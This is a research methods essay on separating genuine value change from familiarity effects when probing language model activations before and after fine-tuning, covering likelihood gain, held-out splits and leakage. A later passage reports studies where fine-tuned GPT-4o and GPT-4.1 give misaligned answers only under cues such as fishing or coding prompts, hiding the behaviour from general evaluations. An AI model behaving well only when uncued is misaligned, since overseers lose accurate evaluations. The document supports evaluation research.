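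Near-copies in the fine-tuning data can add substantially to a model's familiarity with a text. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted made-up sequences of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They then tested whether the model's loss, divided by another model's loss on the same text, distinguished the inserted sequences from similar ones they had left out. AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies of each sequence and 0.59 with one. When they kept one exact copy and replaced four tokens in each of the other nine, AUC was 0.87. With 32 replacements it was 0.68. Adding nine near-copies to the single exact copy therefore gave about 90% of the AUC gain from adding nine exact copies when four tokens were replaced, and 29% when 32 were. For the later journal version of this research, Imperial College London's *AI models may retain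 and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) gives a figure of 60% to 80% when a tenth of the text differs.

Exact wording still has an effect of its own. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on data with deliberately inserted text began to prefer an inserted sentence to a paraphrase of it after as few as four copies. Rewording a trained prompt probably makes it less familiar, but not new. However, Shilov and colleagues replaced individual tokens, so their results provide little evidence about a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but shares almost no words with the original.

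### Traces of familiarity in the activations

Familiarity can affect a value probe only if it changes the activations the probe reads. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish texts a model had trained on from texts it had not. For Qwen2-7B on the WikiMIA-2024-Hard benchmark, the probe on the best layer had an AUC of 0.78. On two parts of the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model, AUCs were only 0.54 to 0.61.

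Dai and colleagues compared these probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses word frequencies and other surface statistics but no activations. This comparison matters most on WikiMIA, which separates trained from untrained texts by date, because texts from different periods also differ in subject. The probe beat the baseline comfortably there, but activations may encode the period a text describes in ways that word counts miss, so part of the 0.78 could reflect dates. The Tulu 3 results are closer to what a researcher studying fine-tuning would face, and they suggest that training on a prompt leaves a faint trace in the activations.

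In controlled experiments, they fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on some competition mathematics problems and held out others. At each layer, they measured how well a new linear probe could predict the next token of the solution from the activation, which they call decodable information. They also measured how well the model's own output layer could predict that token from the same activation, which they call used information. After supervised fine-tuning, both measures had risen more on trained problems than on held-out ones, and the difference grew with the number of epochs (passes through the data).

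On the same kind of model, a simple probe did not clearly distinguish problems used in fine-tuning from other problems. Its AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, about the same as before fine-tuning. With only 64 problems per run, the model's loss on the solutions was a more sensitive measure, reaching an AUC of 0.61.

Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern. Dai and colleagues tried two methods that other researchers had developed to expose training data by rewarding a model for reconstructing a text. These methods reduced used information overall, but less on trained problems, and the gap reached about 0.18 to 0.20 nats at the final layer. (A nat is the unit of natural-log probability, and 0.69 nats is a factor of two.) There was no comparable gap in decodable information.

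Likelihood failed to identify the trained problems when the reward depended only on the final answer. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B this way on 64 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, mixed with others, and held out another 64. Loss on the reference solutions separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49 both before and after training. Yet the accuracy gap between the groups widened from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9), with the trained problems ahead. Two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the same problems raised the loss AUC to 0.91. After reinforcement learning, a prompt may therefore have shaped the model without becoming any more likely under it.

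A value probe would be most vulnerable to a familiarity signal that looks the same in texts with nothing else in common. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for such a signal using texts that models can recite, such as the MIT software licence. They paired each text with an altered version they wrote in the same style, which the model had not memorized. They trained a probe on all but one pair to tell memorized texts from altered ones, then tested it on the remaining pair.

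A probe can often separate two versions of a text even when the model has memorized neither, so accuracy above 0.5 would not have been enough to show memorization. Rupa and Andy repeated the procedure with two altered versions of each text, neither of which was memorized. In the middle layers, accuracy on this null comparison reached roughly 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. Averaged over layers, accuracy on the memorized texts exceeded the null by 0.347 in Pythia-70M, 0.191 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 in Mistral-7B.

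The null accounts for differences among altered versions, but not for anything that sets originals apart from altered versions in general. The altered MIT licence, for instance, denies permission where the original grants it. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything, still showed a mean gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained network in the same test. The random network's gap was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, whereas the trained network's peaked at the fourth of six layers, so training seems to add to the gap. Memorization probably accounts for only part of each reported gap. That part also comes from texts the models have almost completely memorized, and most fine-tuning prompts get much less exposure.

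### How familiarity can reach a value reading

Suppose familiarity adds roughly the same vector f to the activation of every familiar prompt. The reading of a value probe with direction w then changes by roughly w·f on those prompts. If w has length 1, f has length 12 and the cosine between them is 0.05, the reading rises by 0.6, as in the running example. Dai and colleagues found some support for a consistent f after supervised fine-tuning. They estimated the average activation difference between trained and untrained texts many times from resampled data, and the resulting directions had a mean cosine of 0.96 with one another.

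The directions w and f may overlap because the original model prefers common tasks to strange ones. If it does, how expected a text is will help predict its utility, and w will probably pick up some of that signal. A researcher can check for this before any fine-tuning by correlating the original model's log-probability for each of the probe's training items with the item's utility. If the correlation is strong, the probe may partly measure familiarity.

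Familiarity might also make high-value prompts easier to separate from low-value ones. The nearest evidence concerns truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the appearance of true and false statements, for example by adding typos and stray punctuation or by imitating the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unexpected the altered statements were by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

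As perplexity rose, probes separated true from false statements less well. On one set of simple statements, the AUC of probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell steadily. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set, so the decline cannot come from applying an old probe to new wording, as it might in Zolfaghari's rewording test. The activations had become less informative, at least to probes of this kind.

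The relationship has exceptions, so how expected a text is cannot be the only factor. Translating the statements into French or Spanish hurt separation badly without measurably raising perplexity. Topics that started with lower perplexity were not more robust, and Gemma-3 4B hardly degraded on a test where Llama 3.1 70B degraded sharply.

Applying this to value probes is an inference, because Haller and colleagues studied truth rather than value, and they changed the text, whereas fine-tuning changes the model and leaves the text the same. If the pattern carries over, fine-tuning will move the readings for familiar prompts further apart. The reading for an outcome the model tends to choose might rise from 0.8 to 1.2, and the reading for one it tends to avoid might fall from −0.8 to −1.2, with no change in its choices. A researcher who had tested only outcomes of the first kind would see an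 average rise of 0.4 and could easily mistake it for a change in values.

### Searching the fine-tuning data

Both models had the same original training, so only the fine-tuning data can make a prompt more familiar to one than to the other. This data is usually small enough to search completely. The researcher can start with exact matches, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. The outcome, the question wording and the whole prompt should be searched for separately, because each kind of match indicates a different degree of exposure.

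Exact search misses paraphrases, as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) notes in describing an exact-search tool for web-scale text. Software that tolerates changed words finds more matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that only this kind of search had flagged as having close counterparts in a training corpus.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a two-stage search for matches in meaning. It first retrieves the training items whose text-encoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the test item's vector, and a language model then judges whether each retrieved pair is a duplicate. Checked against human labels, the judge recognized at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated ones. It missed more of the pairs labelled as subsets, 16.5% in one programming benchmark and 30.4% in another.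 With value prompts, a judge may similarly miss that "Poverty in Kenya falls by a tenth" is a special case of a trained outcome about global poverty. It helps to ask the judge separately whether two prompts are the same item and whether they share a topic, and to read the borderline cases by hand.

The search rates each prompt by how much the model was exposed to it during fine-tuning, but finding out how much that exposure changed the model requires measuring both models.

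### Measuring the gain in likelihood

Familiarity has a direct measure, the gain in log-likelihood from the original model to the fine-tuned one:

F(x) = log p₁(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the text and p₁ the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. Long texts would otherwise dominate, so the researcher divides by the number of tokens N:

F(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ [log p₁(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) − log p₀(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)]

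Both models must process exactly the same tokens, u₁ to u_N. An F of 0.69 means that the tokens became twice as probable on average (in the geometric mean), and an F of 1.5 lowers a perplexity of 20 to about 4.5. Taking the difference between the two models removes the effect of how ordinary the text already was, much like the loss ratio used by Shilov and colleagues.

The gain in log probability should be calculated separately for the prompt and the answer, because the gain on the prompt is the better measure of familiarity. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of answering "A" to a poverty question from 0.50 to 0.67. The gain on the answer is log(0.67/0.50), or about 0.29. This is a change in what the model chooses, so it may be the change in values that the researcher is looking for. Adjusting for it as familiarity would remove that finding. The results should report both gains.

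An average can mislead even within the prompt. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) taught a model to recite secret strings, then fine-tuned it further on data without them. They tracked the average loss over the first 20 tokens of each reply. In one run the average rose, but about 99% of the rise came from the standard wording before the secret, and the model still recited every string. In another, the average stayed flat while the share of strings recited fell from 100% to 88%, because the damage affected a token just outside the 20-token window.

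The same can happen with a value prompt, where a six-token outcome may sit inside a sixty-token question. Computing F separately for the outcome, the question wording and the template tokens shows which part became familiar. Fan and colleagues also recommend decoys, strings of the same form that the model never trained on. If an invented outcome in the same style gains as much as a trained one, fine-tuning has made the style familiar rather than that particular outcome.

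### Plotting the change in reading against the gain

With F in hand, the researcher can plot the change in reading Δ(x) against it and fit a line:

Δ(x) = a + βF(x)

The intercept a estimates the change on a prompt that became no more familiar, and β estimates how much the reading changes for each nat of gain. In the following invented example, every prompt uses the trained chat format. The target is the poverty prompt, and the other four describe outcomes whose value the training was not meant to change.

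| Prompt | Exposure | F | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| You receive a kayak | New item, trained question form | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A ferry runs on time | New item, trained question form | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| A bridge reopens | Same item in new wording | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| A town gets a library | Verbatim | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Global poverty falls by a tenth | Verbatim | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A least-squares fit to the four other prompts gives a = 0.91 and β = 0.39. At F = 1.5 the line predicts a change of 0.91 + 0.39 × 1.5, or about 1.5. The poverty reading rose by 2.0, which is 0.5 more than the line predicts. This roughly matches the running example, where the fingerprint and template together contribute 0.9, familiarity 0.6 and value 0.5. A fit to real data would need far more than four prompts, and the 0.5 would have a margin of error.

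The fit has to exclude the poverty prompt. Including it would raise β to 0.59 and shrink the unexplained part from 0.5 to 0.3, because the line would be partly fitted to the change it is meant to help isolate.

A positive slope shows that readings rose more on prompts that became more expected, but not that familiarity caused the rise. Fine-tuning data usually repeat the outcomes whose value they teach, so familiarity and value tend to rise together. A change in values could also make some prompts more familiar. For example, if a model comes to favour lower poverty, sentences about falling poverty may become more expected, and F would then include part of the change in values. In either case, subtracting βF would remove part of a real effect.

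A flat slope is no proof that familiarity is harmless. F may simply have varied too little across the prompts. After reinforcement learning, or when the loss covers only the answers, training can also alter a prompt's activations without making its text more probable. The slope can even be flat because two strong effects cancel. If familiarity pushes readings apart, β might be +0.3 for outcomes the model likes and −0.3 for those it dislikes, which averages to zero. Adding a term for the original reading r₀(x) makes this visible:

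Δ(x) = a + βF(x) + γF(x)r₀(x)

A positive γ means that the readings for familiar prompts moved further from zero, whether they started positive or negative. This works best if the researcher first centres the original readings on their average, since the probe's zero has no natural meaning.

The fit also depends on overlap in F between the poverty prompts and the others. If every poverty prompt comes from the training data, with F near 1.5, and every other prompt has F near 0.1, the researcher has to extend the line far beyond the data used to fit it. A jump in the poverty readings could then come from familiarity or from value, and no regression can separate the two. The researcher needs some poverty prompts that fine-tuning has left unfamiliar.

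## Designing held-out probe prompts

The researcher must keep some poverty prompts out of the training data so that they remain unfamiliar to the model after fine-tuning. The conclusions the researcher can draw from a reading on these prompts depend on exactly what they kept out.

| Kept out of training | Still in training | What a change on these prompts supports |
|---|---|---|
| A pairing of two outcomes, as in the citizens' assembly run | Both outcomes, in other pairings | The model applies what it learned about each outcome to new comparisons |
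| An outcome | Other outcomes on the same topic | The change extends to things the training data never mentioned |
| A question wording | The same outcomes, in other questions | The change does not depend on one way of asking |
| A topic | Outcomes on other topics | The change extends beyond the subjects taught |
| A whole format | The same outcomes, in another format | The change does not depend on the markup or the type of answer |

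A new outcome in the trained question tests whether a change extends to new content, and a trained outcome in a new question tests whether the change persists under new phrasing. A model can pass either test and fail the other, so these rows are not in order of difficulty, and "held out" means little unless the researcher also names the level. Holding out a format needs separate treatment because the format can also affect how well the probe works.

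### The trap in splitting pairs

Suppose a researcher has 60 outcomes, which form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, and sets aside a random fifth of the pairs for testing. The 354 test pairs are new to the model. But each outcome belongs to 59 pairs, about 47 of which are in the training set, so the model has almost certainly trained on every outcome.

Holding out 20 of the 60 outcomes gives a very different picture:

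| Outcomes in the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both among the 40 trained outcomes | 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 |
| One trained, one held out | 40 × 20 = 800 |
| Both held out | 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 |

Only the 780 pairs in the top row can be used for training, because a mixed pair would expose the model to a held-out outcome. The 190 pairs in the bottom row provide less evidence than 190 independent pairs would, because they all come from the same 20 outcomes. A margin of error should therefore come from resampling outcomes rather than pairs.

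Biologists who predict interactions between molecules face the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that scores test pairs separately according to whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in training. The separate scores matter because a model can do well on a mixed pair by using only what it learned about the familiar member. For example, if "less poverty" was preferred in nearly all its training pairs, a probe can usually predict that it will be preferred to a new option without using any information about that option.

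Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, show how well a model can score with such bets when predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Under the usual random split, a baseline that ignored the drug and used only how often each protein had interacted with anything did about as well as sophisticated models. When they rebuilt the test sets so that each drug and each protein had about as many positive pairs as negative ones, baselines of this kind fell close to chance.

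In biology, a score for each protein is a shortcut, because the question is how a protein and a drug fit together. A utility is by definition a score for one outcome, so a model that keeps a score for each trained outcome has learned what the training taught. But it could have learned the scores one by one, without any tendency that would apply to a new outcome. Ahmadian and colleagues' balanced test sets don't help here, because an outcome that the model values highly should win most of its pairs. They also object that holding out every member of a test pair uses up too much data, and it does leave less for training. If Mazeika and colleagues had held out a random quarter of their 373 outcomes, about 7,200 of their 12,746 questions would have been left for training, compared with the 10,196 they used, and about 790 would have paired two held-out outcomes.

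A value probe usually reads one outcome at a time, so the researcher has little choice but to hold out whole outcomes. Randomly splitting the pairs leaves hundreds of held-out questions but no held-out outcomes for the probe to read.

Leakage between training and test sets can inflate a probe's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects figures from an earlier version of the same paper, which used probes to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. One probe read the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference and its exact negative, and a random split of rows often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy was 84.5%. It fell to about 61% when Kirin split the data by pair and fixed an unrelated error that had been lowering the score.

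Another of Kirin's probes labelled single replies as preferred or rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The probe was right only 21.75% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The earlier version treated this low score as a finding about how the model stores preferences. Kirin advises counting the units (here, conversations) that appear in both the training and test sets, and accepting only a count of zero.

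When each prompt pairs two tasks, overlap between prompt sets should be counted by task as well as by pair. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer for their steering experiment on 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on a second set of 150. They report that the two sets shared only two exact pairs, but that 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the first set.

### Making the split

Before training, the researcher should group near-duplicate prompts and then assign each whole group to either the training set or the held-out set. For example, "Global poverty falls by a tenth", "One in ten of the world's poor escapes poverty" and "Poverty in Kenya falls by a tenth" belong in the same group.

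*KinyaMed* (2026), a paper about a text corpus, gives an example of holding out the wrong kind of group. It held out whole families of texts and confirmed that no test text appeared word for word in training and that no family was on both sides of the split. But all 114,321 test texts used a phrase that also appeared in training, and the phrase determined the label. The project's own software had recorded this overlap from the start, but nobody read the field that contained it.

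*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends choosing which groups to hold out with a stable hash, a function that always turns the same name into the same number. The researcher holds out the groups whose number falls below a cut-off. If the researcher later adds outcomes, the old ones stay in the same split, whereas a random shuffle would reassign them without warning, even with the same seed.

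The researcher writes the forced-choice questions only after this step. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) follows the same order with medical images, first assigning patients to training or testing and then pairing images only within each group.

### Screening for what the groups missed

A common screen looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Two standard settings, a 13-word match and a 50-character match, suit long documents but can't flag a short outcome such as "Global poverty falls by a tenth", which has six words and 31 characters. Applying the same screen to complete prompts would flag all of them, because they share the question wording. Removing the question and looking for shared runs of three or four words in the outcomes alone works better.

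Even well-chosen n-grams miss most paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that none of the published screening methods tested removed more than 6.5% of pairs of programming problems already confirmed to be equivalent. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the pairs on one of the two benchmarks and 0.6% on the other.

Similarity between text-encoder vectors is a better way to find duplicates. In the same study, matches with a cosine above 0.8 were true duplicates 60% to 85% of the time, while almost none were at the low end of the range. Checking only the closest match can miss duplicates. For competition programming problems, the closest match was a duplicate in 28.4% of cases, but 75.9% of the problems had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches in each training dataset. The researcher should therefore check many of the closest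 matches, or have a language model check them.

To check how far held-out outcomes are from the training data, find the most similar training item for each one and plot the distribution of those similarities. *Refnd* (2026), a paper about splitting biological datasets, does this for its test items. Its random split left many test peptides with a training neighbour far above the paper's 50% similarity limit, some of them nearly identical. Grouping by similarity left only a few above the limit.

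### Matching the two sets

If the trained and held-out prompts differ in more than whether the model was trained on them, any of those differences could explain a gap between their readings. The properties that matter most are length, topic and starting utility, meaning how highly the model rated the outcome before fine-tuning. Length affects how much text lies between the outcome and the token the probe reads. Topic affects the reading directly, since probes rely heavily on what a text is about. Starting utility matters because familiarity may make high readings higher and low readings lower. Readings for a trained set of mostly well-liked outcomes would then rise relative to those for a held-out set of disliked ones, even if the model's values had not changed.

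The simplest method is to sort the groups into matched pairs before training. The two groups in each pair have the same topic, similar length and similar utility in the original model, and the hash determines which one to hold out.

A text-only classifier can then check whether the held-out prompts match the trained ones. The researcher trains it on word counts or text-encoder vectors from most of the prompts to tell the two sets apart, then tests it on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the sets match, but the test is weak when they are small. With 20 held-out and 40 trained prompts, guessing gives an AUC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of cases, so 0.60 is consistent with chance, and even 0.50 doesn't guarantee a match.

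The classifier's most predictive features are worth checking even when its AUC is modest. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a creative writing dataset in which a moderation bot's message template went unnoticed, even though the two classes had been balanced for length and cleared of duplicates. A list of the most distinctive three-word sequences would have revealed it immediately. In another of the paper's datasets, a probe on text embeddings separated two classes of captions with an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 after both classes received the same typographic clean-up. Value prompts run the same risk if one person writes the training outcomes and another person or a language model later writes the held-out ones.

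### Training two models on swapped halves

Matching cannot cover properties that nobody thought of. A crossover design deals with those by making every outcome both trained and held out. The researcher divides the outcomes into halves, P and Q, and fine-tunes two copies of the original model with the same settings, copy 1 on questions about P and copy 2 on questions about Q. Write Δ₁(P) for the average change in the reading on P's outcomes in copy 1, and so on. The effect of having trained on an outcome is then

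E = ½ [ (Δ₁(P) − Δ₁(Q)) + (Δ₂(Q) − Δ₂(P)) ]

Here is an invented example:

| | Outcomes in P | Outcomes in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1, trained on P | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Copy 2, trained on Q | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The estimated effect is 0.8 from copy 1 alone and 0.6 from copy 2 alone. The average, E = 0.7, is the better estimate. If P's outcomes tend to rise by 0.1 more than Q's for some unrelated reason, that adds 0.1 to one copy's difference and subtracts 0.1 from the other's, so it cancels in the average. A shift that affects all of one copy's readings equally cancels within that copy's difference.

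E includes every effect of exposure to a particular outcome, including familiarity and any value learned for that outcome alone. The average change on held-out outcomes, (1.2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.35, includes any value that generalized, along with the fingerprint and the template effect. The crossover therefore separates effects specific to trained outcomes from more general ones, but neither number measures values alone.

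The design requires an extra training run and leaves much of the data unused. Splitting 60 outcomes in half gives 435 pairs within each half, but the 900 pairs that join the halves are not used. Because part of the fingerprint is specific to each run, repeating both runs with different random seeds also helps.

### The probe's own training items

Probe prompts should not appear in the items used to fit the probe or in the fine-tuning data. Regression fits the probe partly to chance patterns in the original model's activations on the fitting items, which brings its readings on those items closer to the fitted utilities. Fine-tuning disrupts these patterns, so the readings move back toward the average, which can be mistaken for a change in values.

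The choice of items also affects what the probe measures. To test their probes on unseen topics, Gilg and colleagues held out each of 14 topics in turn. The correlation with utilities fell from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen-3.5-122B and from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma-3-27B. A probe can therefore rank tasks on a topic it was not trained on, though somewhat less accurately.

The direction of the probe was less stable than its accuracy. In a further test on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues removed one of their five sources of tasks at a time, dropped every comparison involving a removed task, and fitted the utilities and the probe again. The cosine between the new direction and the original one varied widely:

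| Source removed | Tasks left, of 4,000 | Cosine with the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (short instructions) | 3,000 | 0.705 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2,996 | 0.748 |
| STRESS-TEST (conflicts between values) | 3,398 | 0.801 |
| WildChat (user messages to ChatGPT) | 3,001 | 0.830 |
| BailBench (harmful requests) | 3,600 | 0.959 |

A cosine of 0.705 is an angle of about 45°. Some of that angle comes from having less data. Gilg and colleagues do not give the cosine after removing 1,000 tasks at random, which would show how much. But Alpaca, MATH and WildChat each supplied about 1,000 tasks, and removing them one at a time gave cosines from 0.705 to 0.830, so which tasks are missing seems to matter too.

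To use such refits in a before-and-after comparison, the researcher applies all five probes to both models and checks whether the poverty readings rise after fine-tuning with every probe. If the rise disappears when one source is left out of the probe's training set, the rise depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks.

### When nobody made a split

Often the fine-tuned model already exists. If its training data are available, the researcher can search them for outcomes that were never used, or write new outcomes in the same style and screen them against the data. The text-only classifier is especially important for prompts written after fine-tuning. A researcher with the data and enough computing power can also repeat the fine-tuning with a proper split, but the results then describe the new model, and apply to the old one only by inference.

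If the fine-tuning data are secret, it may be possible to extract some of them from the fine-tuned model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the chat template tokens that precede a user's message. Because developers introduce the template during post-training, the text the models generated tended to resemble post-training data. For OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public, many samples were nearly identical to real examples. One matched an arithmetic question from the training data except for the numbers in the answer options. Its similarity to the original was 0.986 when measured with a text encoder. A character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for memorized text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching undercounts such cases by at least a factor of ten.

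Sampling this way from both the original and the fine-tuned model would show which subjects and question forms are new. It may not work after a small LoRA run, since OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning used 939,000 examples. An outcome that never appears in the samples may also still have been in the data, so the researcher should check its gain in log-likelihood and call it "probably unseen" instead of "held out".

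### Held-out prompts that are still too close

Training can affect results on prompts that were held out of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports experiments that trained a model on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 on the other. Related benchmarks mostly showed no gain, but they were imperfect comparisons, and on one the model scored near chance throughout.

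The trained and untrained halves had the same authors, style and kind of answer, and a model can learn those regularities without becoming better at reasoning in general. A list of outcomes also has such regularities. If the assembly consistently preferred outcomes that benefit many people, a fine-tuned model could learn this preference for short descriptions of world events and still make the same choices as before in every other setting. Probe readings on held-out outcomes from the same list would change, but this would support a claim only about that list and similar outcomes.

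### Prompts so far away that they miss a real change

The natural response is to choose prompts as unlike the training data as possible. Two studies from 2026 show why this can fail.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. To test other researchers' proposal to dilute the bad examples with harmless ones, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe. Fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. They then asked the models eight open questions, each in a general version and a version that referred to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

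The general questions drew no misaligned answers at any mixture, but the other versions did. For GPT-4o trained on 20% fish recipes, "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, and a question about making quick money in the maritime industry drew them 4.3% of the time. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" drew none.

A cue in the format had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. With that prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when 20% of the training data was insecure code. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

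Other interventions hid the behaviour in a similar way. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without it. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1 looked normal on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar teaching pretext. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

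Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found narrow changes after training on data with nothing wrong in it. For each of three subjects, they wrote 1,000 training examples with answers appropriate to their setting, such as selecting animals by sex on a farm or keeping research data so others can reproduce a result. They also wrote 1,000 test questions per subject for which the same answer would be wrong, such as selecting people by sex for a job or keeping an app user's private data. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used another language model to grade the answers.

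| Subject | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The effect rarely spread to other topics. After training on the privacy data, the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality stayed between 2.0% and 5.3%, and no model's rate exceeded 2% on the general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The largest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate on privacy questions rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after training on the safety data. An evaluator who used only the general questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

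Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, so the rates do not show how common the problem is. Shared words explain part of the effect. When they had a language model reword the privacy questions as thoroughly as possible, the rate fell but stayed well above the original models' level.

Their measurements of activations are more directly relevant to probes. At the last token of the question, the original models' activations for a training question and a test question were nearly as similar as those for two training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions. Adding the average training-question shift to an original model's activations on test questions produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector did. Hiring and cattle breeding would normally be labelled as different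 topics, yet these models processed questions about them in much the same way. Topic labels can therefore be a poor guide to how far a prompt is from training, so it helps to also compare the original model's activations on each probe prompt with those on the training prompts.

Both studies measured answers. It is unknown whether a value probe would have detected the change on neutral prompts, where the answers looked normal.

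### Sampling distance in steps

Held-out prompts can be too close to the training prompts or too far from them, so relying on a single set is risky. It is safer to write prompts at several distances and look at how the change varies with distance. The table shows three patterns that could follow from the same result on a trained prompt. The numbers are invented. Each is the change left after subtracting what the prompt's familiarity predicts, and this remainder was 0.5 for the trained poverty prompt.

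| Probe prompt | Memorized answers | Value learned narrowly | Value learned broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: "Global poverty falls by a tenth" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reworded: "One in ten of the world's poor escapes poverty" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New outcome, same topic: "More families can afford school meals" | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neighbouring topic: "A vaccine halves deaths from malaria" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
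| Unrelated: "You receive a kayak" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect fades with distance in all three columns, so fading alone does not show that the model merely memorized answers. Where it fades is more informative. An effect that comes from memorized answers should mostly disappear when the wording changes. An effect that comes from a narrow value should survive rewording and extend to new outcomes on the same topic, then weaken outside that topic. This distinction is not sharp, because a model might also learn to value one particular outcome however a prompt phrases it, without changing how it values similar outcomes.

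Restoring a cue from training helps distinguish a value that applies narrowly from one that doesn't affect a prompt's reading at all. Following Dubiński and colleagues' paired questions, the researcher can present the same held-out outcome once in a neutral context and once with a single feature of the training data, such as its question wording. If fine-tuning changes the reading only when the cue is present, the model has learned a value that applies under certain conditions. The researcher should also run the cued version through the original model, in case the cue alone changes the reading.

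The probe's accuracy may also fall with distance, as it did in Gilg and colleagues' test on unseen topics. The researcher can check this by measuring how well the readings predict the original model's choices at each step. If they predict choices about poverty well but choices about malaria poorly, unchanged readings on the malaria prompts are only weak evidence that fine-tuning had no effect there.

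Each step needs enough prompts. If the change varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.12 for the average over 25 prompts and 0.17 for the difference between two steps. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 would be clear, but a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would need nearly 300 prompts per step to reach two standard errors.

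## Choosing a chat format and a token position for both models

A researcher can keep an outcome out of the fine-tuning data, but the chat template is usually in every example. If the probe prompts use the same template, they all contain tokens that the model saw thousands of times during fine-tuning and may now process differently. Dropping the template avoids those tokens but gives a chat model a kind of input it rarely receives. The researcher has to choose what markup to put around the prompts and which token to read, and either choice can change the result.

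### What chat training does to the template tokens

Of the template tokens, only those after the message can carry information about it, and they are the last tokens the model processes before it replies. Chat training encourages the model to store information there, while a base model's training on raw text does little to encourage this.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate direction vector in each model, and it is "chat-only" if its vector in the base model has almost zero length. In their more reliable version of the crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

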